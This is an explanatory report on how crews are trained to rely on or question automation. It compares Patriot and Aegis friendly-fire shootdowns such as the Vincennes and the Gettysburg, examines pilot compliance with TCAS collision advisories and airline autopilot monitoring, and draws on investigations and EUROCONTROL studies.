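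Job rotation made it hard to learn anything more demanding. Hawley and Mares cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. The basic operator course would provide about 800 hours, even if every hour of a 40-hour week counted as practice. Operators have to get the rest in their units, but the Army often reassigns them too soon. Of the 20 soldiers who used the trainer, 11 had been in their current assignment for six months or less.

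Personnel rotation didn't remove the old habits, because newcomers received much of the same training. In the units that Graves and colleagues visited, soldiers trained new crew members on top of their normal jobs, often with little preparation for teaching. They relied on their own experience, the unit's existing materials, or whatever they could put together themselves. The habit of trusting drills could therefore persist after everyone who had served in 2003 had left.

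Even the quick fixes may have made this worse. Graves and colleagues noticed that the extra firing restrictions on some deployments replaced potential decisions with fixed procedures or requests for approval. Such restrictions can prevent a bad launch, but they also give crews less practice at judging doubtful tracks themselves.

The old teaching also lasted because part of it was sound. Drills make crews fast, and Graves and colleagues judged that a missile getting through could be far worse than a friendly-fire loss. Hawley's team wanted the Army to add a second stage of training rather than abolish drills, but by 2017 the Army had only partly added that stage.

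Similar weaknesses have since contributed to friendly fire in the Navy. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a Navy investigation which found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the service shooting down one of its own F/A-18s. The case suggests that the problem is not limited to Patriot or the Army, but it doesn't show whether Patriot crews have improved since 2017.

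## US Navy Aegis crews: trained to decide for themselves

Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard air-defence system, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Like Patriot, it can identify a target and fire at it automatically, but the Navy has left more of that work to its crews. Two of those crews still shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner that its crew reported as descending, although Aegis had correctly recorded it as climbing. In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet after its crew wrongly assumed that key equipment was working.

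### Aegis and Patriot compared

Kahn and colleagues matched the two systems' functions and found them very similar.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track by hand | An operator judges it from its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| Identifying a track automatically | Three separate rules send IFF challenges, label tracks and remove false tracks from the display | One automatic identification mode |
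| Recommending an engagement | "Auto SM" picks out threats and prompts the crew to engage | Semi-automatic mode does the same and ranks the threats |
| Firing automatically | "Auto-Special" fires at targets that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | Automatic mode does the same |

The Aegis settings that the Navy calls "doctrines" are software rules that a crew switches on, not official guidance. There are three rules for identification, so crews can let the computer send the IFF challenges and still label the tracks themselves.

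These rules can be very narrow. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) describes one running on the Vincennes that labelled an unknown track "assumed enemy" only if, among other conditions, it was above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots and never got above 13,500 feet, so the decision to treat it as hostile came from people.

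### How the Navy staffed and taught identification

A Patriot van has two operators, while the Vincennes had 17 posts in its main air-defence watch, most of them in the combat information centre, the room from which the captain commands the ship in battle. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors help to identify each track and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. On the Vincennes, only the captain and one other senior officer could authorise the release of weapons.

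Sailors qualify for each post separately by meeting written standards. The enlisted sailors in the Vincennes's combat information centre had all qualified for the posts they held that day. The officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training.

Kahn and colleagues' main evidence that the Navy taught crews to doubt their equipment is a 1991 training manual, which warns that IFF may be malfunctioning. If an aircraft doesn't reply, the manual advises sending friendly aircraft to look at it, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". So the manual teaches crews to doubt the equipment, but to lean towards shooting when they don't have time to check. It also tells sailors to train "until actions become almost second nature", which sounds rather like the drills that investigators criticised in the Army.

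The manual was also published three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned. The ship's training records are better evidence. The Navy sent the Vincennes to the Persian Gulf at short notice in April 1988. The ship left a fleet exercise early and missed two exercises designed for the region. It made up for some of this with four days of training off the Philippines. In one exercise, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, including normal flights near an American air base.

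In the exercise, the crew told friend from foe mainly by an encrypted military IFF signal. Airliners don't send one, so the exercise did little to prepare the crew to tell an airliner from a hostile jet. The investigators nevertheless rated the ship's training satisfactory.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It was a scheduled flight to Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people aboard. A sailor labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that originated in Iran.

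The identification operator then saw a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner wasn't sending it. The operator had pointed a separate IFF device at the airport and had to adjust its range by hand to follow the aircraft, so the device may have picked up a military plane on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's own code, which was of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the air-defence coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor missed the flight, partly because of the darkness, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

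One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. By then others were calling it an F-14, and in the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed everyone aboard.

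Aegis's data tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Three crew members remembered something quite different:

| Distance from the Vincennes | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Missile impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

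Some of these memories may date from after the impact, since the falling aircraft passed through 7,800 feet about 35 seconds later. But that can't explain the reports of a descent that Rogers heard before firing.

The crew had the correct altitudes. Over roughly three minutes, they read out 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in radio warnings to the aircraft. But nobody seems to have combined these readings into a trend. The large screens in front of the senior officers could not show altitude, so the officers had to read it from a small numerical display at their consoles.

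Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from Aegis. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the computer was wrong and the crews believed it.

It is not a simple case of underreliance, though. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in endorsing the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied an altitude and an IFF code, which the crew had to interpret, so they had no correct identification from Aegis to reject. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began when an operator took a stray electronic signal at face value, which is closer to overreliance.

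Rogers's main air-defence adviser, an officer with five years on the ship, passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he had realised "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew and thought reliable. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's reports, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. A large team provides several checks only if its members examine the evidence separately, and this crew mostly relied on what others said.

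### Stress and expectation

The investigators could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so they called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. The specialists thought the petty officer had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. The aircraft was also flying towards the ship and did not answer the crew's warnings.

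There is also good evidence that the crew was under stress. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the Vincennes turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. One sailor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile-guidance radar, while the inexperienced air-defence coordinator struggled through the steps to authorise it. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that putting this officer in the post had removed a check on the other operators' reports.

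Still, the specialists who diagnosed scenario fulfillment arrived only after the hearings were over. Fogarty, who drew heavily on their conclusions, agreed that the petty officer appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit a preconceived scenario. He was more cautious about the effect, saying that stress and such distortion "may have played a major role" in the shootdown.

It is also unclear how much the wrong altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft could have attacked even from 13,000 feet, and Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much as he treated an F-14. If Crowe was right, training the crew to read Aegis correctly might not have saved the airliner. Changing the rule for labelling aircraft from Iran might have helped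 more, and Crist ordered it corrected.

### What the Navy changed after 1988

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. No one faced discipline. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that changed just as the captain was about to fire. Crist suggested adding measures of stress to battle simulations.

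The Navy also studied the shootdown in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on a decision support system for crews. Kahn and colleagues cite its work for causes other than automation bias, including the design of the Aegis interface, framing errors (when the way a situation is first presented distorts later judgements) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes).

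These causes call for different training from the kind Patriot crews lacked. Patriot operators needed to know that the computer could mistake a jet for a missile. On the Vincennes, general warnings about the computer could have made things worse, because its altitude reading was the best evidence against what the crew believed. The crew needed practice in looking for evidence that it was wrong, and someone assigned to recheck the altitude.

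### The Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier when the crew mistook them for hostile missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Seck reports that the crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

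Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators found people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly: identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. The article quotes the investigators as blaming "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The crew also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

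TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed often, but those on duty that night did not know it was out. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. In 1991 the Navy's manual taught sailors that IFF sometimes fails, but a crew can't learn from a manual whether it is working on a given night. If the crew did follow the manual's advice for an aircraft that doesn't reply, that would also have steered them towards firing when time was short.

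The investigators also criticised the crew's readiness. The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with it. Its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, which led to the Houthi attack. An official in the group told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together before the deployment, adding, "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'". The investigators judged watchstanders' skills deficient both on the ship and across the group.

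U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. This short summary leaves out the faulty equipment and the crew's trust in it. Yet an officer told reporters that the IFF problem was partly a software fault that also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has also started 15 training initiatives.

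Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called wrong given all the information available to the ship. It is hard to judge what difference better training would have made, because several other safeguards had also failed. A landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The Navy also blacked out many of the report's conclusions.

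### Can the comparison isolate training?

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human, and acknowledge that both approaches can fail. They published in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired.

The Gettysburg incident weakens the contrast. If Navy training produced a lasting preference for human judgement, Navy crews should mostly err by overriding or ignoring working equipment. The Vincennes partly fits that pattern, but the Gettysburg's crew trusted faulty equipment, much as the Patriot crews had. The two incidents were 36 years apart, however, so the crews may have had very different training, and the Navy may have lost a habit it once taught.

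The comparison also relies on documents from different periods. Kahn and colleagues took Patriot's functions from a 1987 Army manual, and Aegis's from the 1991 Navy manual and Calfee's *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), a master's thesis. These sources are reasonable evidence of what the machines could do, but much weaker evidence of how crews behaved when the accidents happened.

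The services also differed in much more than training. In 2003 Patriot crews of two, working in a van with poor communications, were guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for deliberation. The Vincennes had a much larger team, but it was fighting gunboats at the same time. Many of the Navy's checks require several people, so Navy training alone would not have enabled the Patriot crews to carry them out.

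There were too few accidents to compare the two services' rates. Suppose we count the Gettysburg's two missiles as one event, so that each service had two accidents. If accidents happen independently, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 accidents in a period of that length. The real uncertainty is larger, because the two Patriot shootdowns happened in the same war and shared several causes.

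We also don't know how many chances each service had to make a mistake, which makes their friendly-fire records hard to compare. The Navy had one incident, and Seck reports that the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Patriot had two incidents in 11 engagements. The Navy's record looks much better, but attempted attacks are not engagements, the Navy faced far more real missiles, and neither figure counts the times a crew correctly held its fire.

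Kahn and colleagues' more modest claim that two services can run very similar machines in different ways still holds. No one knows whether the Navy's way made a wrongful shootdown less likely.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same airliner. Its captain heard the Vincennes report an F-14, noted an altitude of about 11,000 feet and decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. The Sides had an easier decision, since it wasn't in the gun battle and the aircraft wasn't heading for it. But both crews were in the Navy, so the Navy's general approach to training can't explain why only one of them thought the aircraft was attacking.

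## Airline collision warnings: pilots trained to obey the machine

Airline pilots learn to act at once on a computer's warning, the same habit that got Patriot crews into trouble. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues resolution advisories when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots must follow them even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. The rule is sound because TCAS usually has better data than the pilot does and because the other crew's safety may depend on the pilot following the advisory. The rule became explicit after a 2002 collision in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Radar recordings made since then suggest that pilots often respond late or too weakly.

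### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS works independently of controllers on the ground. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that it queries nearby aircraft by radio once a second. Transponders on those aircraft reply automatically, usually giving the aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from how long the reply takes and estimates when the two aircraft will be closest. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, pilots hear "traffic, traffic", a cue to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger grows, they hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

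TCAS gives only vertical instructions, because it measures the other aircraft's bearing too roughly to choose between left and right. It compares a climb with a descent and picks whichever leaves the larger gap between the aircraft. In both cases it assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

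Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from a collision, and TCAS directs one to climb and the other to descend. If both pilots respond as TCAS assumes, each aircraft moves about 460 feet in that time, and they pass about 920 feet apart. If one pilot does nothing, they pass about 460 feet apart. If that pilot goes the wrong way at the same rate, the aircraft are still at the same height and collide. The pilot who obeyed would then have been safer ignoring the advisory, but had no way of knowing that.

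### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were cruising at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Problems and errors at the air traffic control centre had put them on a collision course. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller began telling the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, the automated collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.

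The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then issued commands for the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board both.

TCAS could reverse its advisories, but its designers had not planned well for a pilot who disobeyed. Only the unit with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, and that was the Tupolev's. It projected the Tupolev's path as if the crew were obeying its instruction to climb, so until the last few seconds it predicted a safe gap. Kuchar and Drumm found that the DHL aircraft's unit probably would not have prevented the collision either, because the software blocked reversals between aircraft within 100 feet of each other's altitude.

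EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, looked for similar cases and found ten, including Überlingen. It estimated that such cases occurred more than 50 times a year in European skies and might cause a collision about every four years. A later version of the software, 7.1, checks whether the aircraft is following its advisory. If it isn't, the software can issue a reversed advisory to the crew that is complying, provided at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017).

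The guidance given to the Russian crew helps explain their choice. German accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tu-154's operations manual gave priority to keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions, and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The Flight Safety Foundation later quoted similar guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which described TCAS as "a backup" to visual avoidance and air traffic control but also called an immediate response essential. People normally turn to a backup when the main system has failed, and a crew hearing clear instructions from a controller has little reason to think that air traffic control has failed.

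The message to pilots changed within weeks. In August 2002 the international pilots' federation circulated EUROCONTROL's first bulletin on the subject and told its members to "Follow the RA", as it recalled in IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA*. In EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1*, the organisation also asked airlines to review their training courses. (ACAS is the international name for this kind of system.)

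The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, now gives the advisory precedence over the controller. The British version of the rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. A stall or ground-proximity warning, for example, takes priority over the advisory.

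### Why obedience is the right lesson here

A Patriot crew that wrongly obeys its computer may kill a friendly pilot, whereas an airline pilot who follows an unnecessary TCAS advisory usually leaves the assigned altitude briefly and then returns to it. For TCAS, k in the earlier formula for unequal harms is therefore far below 1, so checking advisories would do more good than harm only if the pilot were extraordinarily good at spotting bad ones.

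There is little reason to think that pilots can judge a collision threat better than the warning system. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL favours trusting the system first because the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, and because a pilot looking out of the window may have spotted the wrong aircraft. The pilot also has only about five seconds to start responding.

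Following an advisory can still go wrong. In April 2005, near Boston, a pilot followed an advisory to descend while another aircraft, which had no TCAS, also began to descend, presumably because its pilot had seen the first aircraft and was trying to avoid it. TCAS reversed its advisory too late to help, and the two came within 100 feet vertically and about a third of a nautical mile horizontally. TCAS also has no information about weather or about aircraft without transponders, which is one reason the pilot keeps the final decision. But knowing about these exceptions doesn't give the pilot a reliable way to recognise a bad advisory in time.

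### What the radar recordings show

Stanislaw Drozdowski and Mateusz Michalski of EUROCONTROL examined whether pilots obeyed TCAS, using a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The aircraft's transponder reports each TCAS advisory to the ground, so they could compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. In *What's Going On Up There?* (2020), they reported that pilots had correctly followed only 38% of first advisories after eight seconds. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one instructed.

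Most of the pilots counted in the 34% figure were not repeating the Russian crew's mistake. The study compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude next to another aircraft's. If a pilot had started to slow a fast climb but was still climbing at eight seconds, the study counted this as an opposite response. In the corrected data, 315 of the 348 opposite responses were to level-off advisories.

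The eight-second limit was also harsh for other advisories. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent, and so misses the limit by 0.1 seconds.

After comments on the first edition, EUROCONTROL added a second method of assessing compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, gave pilots credit for changing their vertical speed in the right direction at the expected rate, even if they had not yet reached the target. They kept the original method for comparison.

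| Response to first advisory | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

On the second method, almost no pilots did the opposite of what TCAS advised, but only about half followed the advisory properly. Compliance was lower for the most demanding advisories, which tell pilots to climb or descend. Of 270 such advisories, pilots were following 85 (31%) after eight seconds and had not measurably responded to 63 (23%). After 12 seconds, they were following 26% of those still in force, so more time did not seem to help. But this comparison is a little unfair, because an advisory ends when the conflict does, so the ones that last may disproportionately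 be those that pilots flew badly.

Radar measures pilots' compliance imperfectly. The recordings update every four seconds and don't show exactly when an advisory began, and the tracking software estimates vertical speed instead of reading it from the aircraft. Flight recorders would be better, but airlines typically don't share the results. The study also did not examine why pilots failed to comply.

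There is some evidence that poor responses reduced the margin of safety. In the closest encounters, pilots who correctly followed an advisory to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The average was 295 feet for those who responded too weakly or not at all, and 60 feet for those who went the wrong way. These averages come from four, 12 and two cases respectively, so they are only suggestive.

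Kuchar and Drumm found even weaker compliance in the United States. Only 13% of pilots' responses to climb advisories around Boston in 2005 and 2006 were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the wrong direction. American controllers more often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight in good weather, so many of these pilots probably saw no danger.

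### What pilots report

For its 2017 study, EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots in 90 countries with support from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory in the previous five years and continued with the survey, 194 (15%) recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely.

That is 15% of pilots, not of advisories, although EUROCONTROL confused the two on its *TCAS RA Not Followed* poster. Some pilots had received several advisories. By the 2017 study's estimate, pilots failed to follow about 229 of at least 2,048 advisories, or 11%.

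The radar figures are much worse than the survey's 11%, but the two studies measured different things. A pilot who levelled off after 15 seconds would probably remember following the advisory, but the response would count as late in the radar study. The survey was also voluntary and relied on pilots admitting that they had broken a rule, so the true figure is probably higher than 11%.

The survey is more useful for the reasons pilots gave for not following advisories. In 59 of 131 answers (45%), pilots said they had seen the other aircraft and either decided to avoid it by sight or saw no need to act. Another 20 said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and 14 said they were too close to the ground. EUROCONTROL thought about 38% of the failures to follow advisories might have been legitimate. Seeing the other aircraft was the reason given for almost three-quarters of the rest.

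Only five pilots blamed a contradictory instruction from a controller. The lesson of Überlingen may therefore have reduced pilots' deference to controllers more than their confidence in their own eyes. Contradictory instructions may also simply be rarer than sightings.

Sightings can't explain every failure, though. In the survey, 46% of reported failures happened below 3,000 feet, where aircraft close on each other more slowly and are easier to see, but the radar study found poor responses at high altitude too. In June 2011 the crew of a Hahn Air business jet over Switzerland received an advisory to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend, and passed a Germanwings airliner with about 50 feet of vertical separation. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced managers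 at the company, and investigators could not explain their decision.

### Practical drift

A pilot can know a rule, pass every test on it and still gradually stop applying it. The organisational scholar Scott Snook called this slow movement of everyday practice away from written procedure "practical drift". He described it in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994.

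People who write safety rules usually have to plan for situations in which everyone's actions depend on everyone else's. These situations are rare, so on most days people skip steps that seem pointless and nothing bad happens. But each group still assumes that the others are following the original rule, which becomes dangerous when their actions do depend on each other.

Pilots have many opportunities to drift away from obeying TCAS. In 84% of the European encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so there was no coordinated manoeuvre for a disobedient pilot to disrupt. TCAS can also issue an advisory to level off when controllers have already assigned the two aircraft altitudes 1,000 feet apart. A pilot who continues to the assigned altitude will then be safe, and may conclude that the advisory was a nuisance. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots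 often delay levelling off until they reach that altitude.

Pilots around Boston had even more reason to become sceptical, because aircraft there received an advisory about once every 116 flight hours, typically ten times the rate around European airports. Many of these advisories occurred when aircraft were passing each other safely in good weather.

A November 2011 case shows how such a habit can endanger others. A Finnair Boeing 757 was descending towards a Thomas Cook 757 when its crew received an advisory to climb. They kept descending, and later reported having the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had obeyed their advisory to descend, and TCAS had to reverse it to a climb.

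Drift is a plausible but unproven explanation. The radar study and the survey are each a single snapshot, so they can't show whether pilots obeyed after training and then became less obedient over the years. Some pilots may never have responded fast enough. The Russian crew at Überlingen is not a clear example of drift either, because the written guidance was contradictory.

If drift is the problem, airlines need to give pilots feedback on advisories that ended safely as well as on near misses. EUROCONTROL recommends using recorded flight data for this, because a pilot who ignored an advisory and landed without incident may otherwise get no feedback.

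### What training has achieved

Pilots rarely receive a real advisory, so training has to supply nearly all of their experience in responding to one. In the first edition of the European radar study, there was one advisory about every 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot flying 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

Most airline pilots practise regularly. Among survey respondents who described an advisory they had followed, 90% said they were tested on TCAS every year. Annual testing was nearly as common, at 84%, among those who described an advisory they had not followed.

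Which advisories pilots practise may matter more. About 80% of pilots surveyed had trained for an ordinary climb, but only about 30% had trained for crossing advisories, which are harder to obey because the pilot has to fly through the other aircraft's altitude to get away from it. No one told EUROCONTROL they had trained for reversals, but its published list of answers doesn't include reversals, so respondents may not have had the option. In the radar study, pilots failed to follow more than half of the advisories that TCAS had strengthened or reversed, although there were few of these.

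Surprise in training may matter too. Of the pilots who had failed to follow an advisory, 58% said that instructors warned them before a simulator exercise that it would include one, compared with 46% of those who had followed theirs. EUROCONTROL concluded that unannounced exercises prepare pilots better. That is plausible, but airlines that run unannounced exercises may also train pilots better in other ways.

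The best direct evidence on training comes from experiments by Amy Pritchett and Elizabeth Fleming at Georgia Tech. For *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), they had airline pilots fly in a simulator with a full version of TCAS and an air traffic controller. The pilots joined a busy stream of aircraft arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

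On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was in force, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. The second figure is lower because even a brief lapse rules out full compliance. For example, a pilot who failed to comply for one second of a 30-second advisory would have complied for 96.7% of the time, but not fully. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective.

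Existing courses generally presented advisories as isolated events, according to Fleming and Pritchett (2015) in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*. Their programme combined demonstrations with simulated events in realistic traffic, and exposed pilots to situations in which TCAS and the controller gave conflicting information, much as happened at Überlingen. Across 34 participants, the training significantly changed how pilots responded and increased compliance when the information conflicted. *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS* (Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues, 2013) reported that it also reduced overly aggressive manoeuvres, which have injured passengers and crew on real flights.

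These results suggest that pilots have to practise obeying advisories under realistic pressure, and that telling them the rule is not enough. They are weaker evidence of how much the training would help on real flights. The researchers compared trained pilots with untrained ones from a separate experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Many of the pilots would also not meet a real advisory for years, and any gain from the simulator would have to last that long.

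### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus has tried to solve the problem by giving the pilot less to do. In the older procedure, a pilot who receives an advisory disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly it instead. If the autopilot is off, the pilot follows guidance on the cockpit display. By 2017 the function was available on every Airbus model except the A340.

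A second Airbus function is designed to prevent needless advisories. When a traffic advisory sounds as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, the function reduces the rate of climb or descent so that no advisory to level off is needed. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents both functions as a response to EUROCONTROL's finding that pilots mishandle more than 40% of advisories. Fewer needless advisories might also slow practical drift, because pilots would less often ignore one safely.

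EUROCONTROL's 2017 study identified automatic execution as the only cockpit measure that could limit the harm when pilots fail to follow an advisory correctly. It should help most with late and weak responses, the most common failures in the radar data. In the survey, the aircraft was under automatic control for about 70% of the advisories that pilots followed and 59% of those they did not. Automatic execution could therefore have covered many of the failures, but not those that happened while the pilot was flying by hand.

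If the right response is nearly always immediate obedience, there is little reason to make a surprised person carry it out by hand. Training can bring pilots closer to the response TCAS was designed for, but they can forget the drill between simulator sessions. An autopilot doesn't have that problem, and it can react in less than five seconds. This argument applies only where human checking adds almost nothing. Automating the response on a Patriot battery would remove the operator's chance to save a misidentified jet.

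Pilots still influenced compliance in the Georgia Tech experiments when automation carried out the advisories. Automatic execution increased the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This may be because pilots took over when the aircraft seemed to be heading towards the danger. They also seldom practise these advisories.

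Pilots of aircraft with the new function still have to learn when to let the autopilot fly and when a stall or ground warning means they should intervene. Those who move from an older aircraft also have to unlearn the habit of disconnecting the autopilot.

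## Airline autopilots and flight computers: pilots trained to monitor and take over

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising the systems that fly the aircraft. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management computer directs both to follow a stored route. Pilots learn to obey a collision advisory, but they have to notice when these systems are doing the wrong thing and take over.

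In the 1980s and 1990s, many airlines taught pilots to use as much automation as possible. Regulators now want pilots to choose the level of automation that suits the task and to fly by hand often enough to stay good at it. Airlines have been slow to change. Before any airline flew the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer and the US regulator had decided what its pilots would learn.

### The "Children of the Magenta" lectures

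In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, a captain and instructor at American Airlines, lectured the airline's pilots on their dependence on automation. Cockpit displays show the programmed route as a magenta line, and Vanderburgh called pilots who could only follow it "children of the magenta".

Vanderburgh described three levels of automation. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand. In the middle, the pilot uses the autopilot but sets the heading, speed and altitude directly. At the highest, the flight management computer directs the autopilot. The highest level takes the least work when the plan stays the same, but if the runway or route changes shortly before landing, both pilots can end up typing when they should be watching where the aircraft is going. Vanderburgh told pilots to drop to a lower level when that happened, and to fly by hand if they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing.

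In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 accepted a late change of runway at Cali, Colombia, and entered the letter R for a radio beacon called Rozo. The flight computer matched the letter to another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. The aircraft hit a mountain while the crew was trying to sort out the route, and 159 people died.

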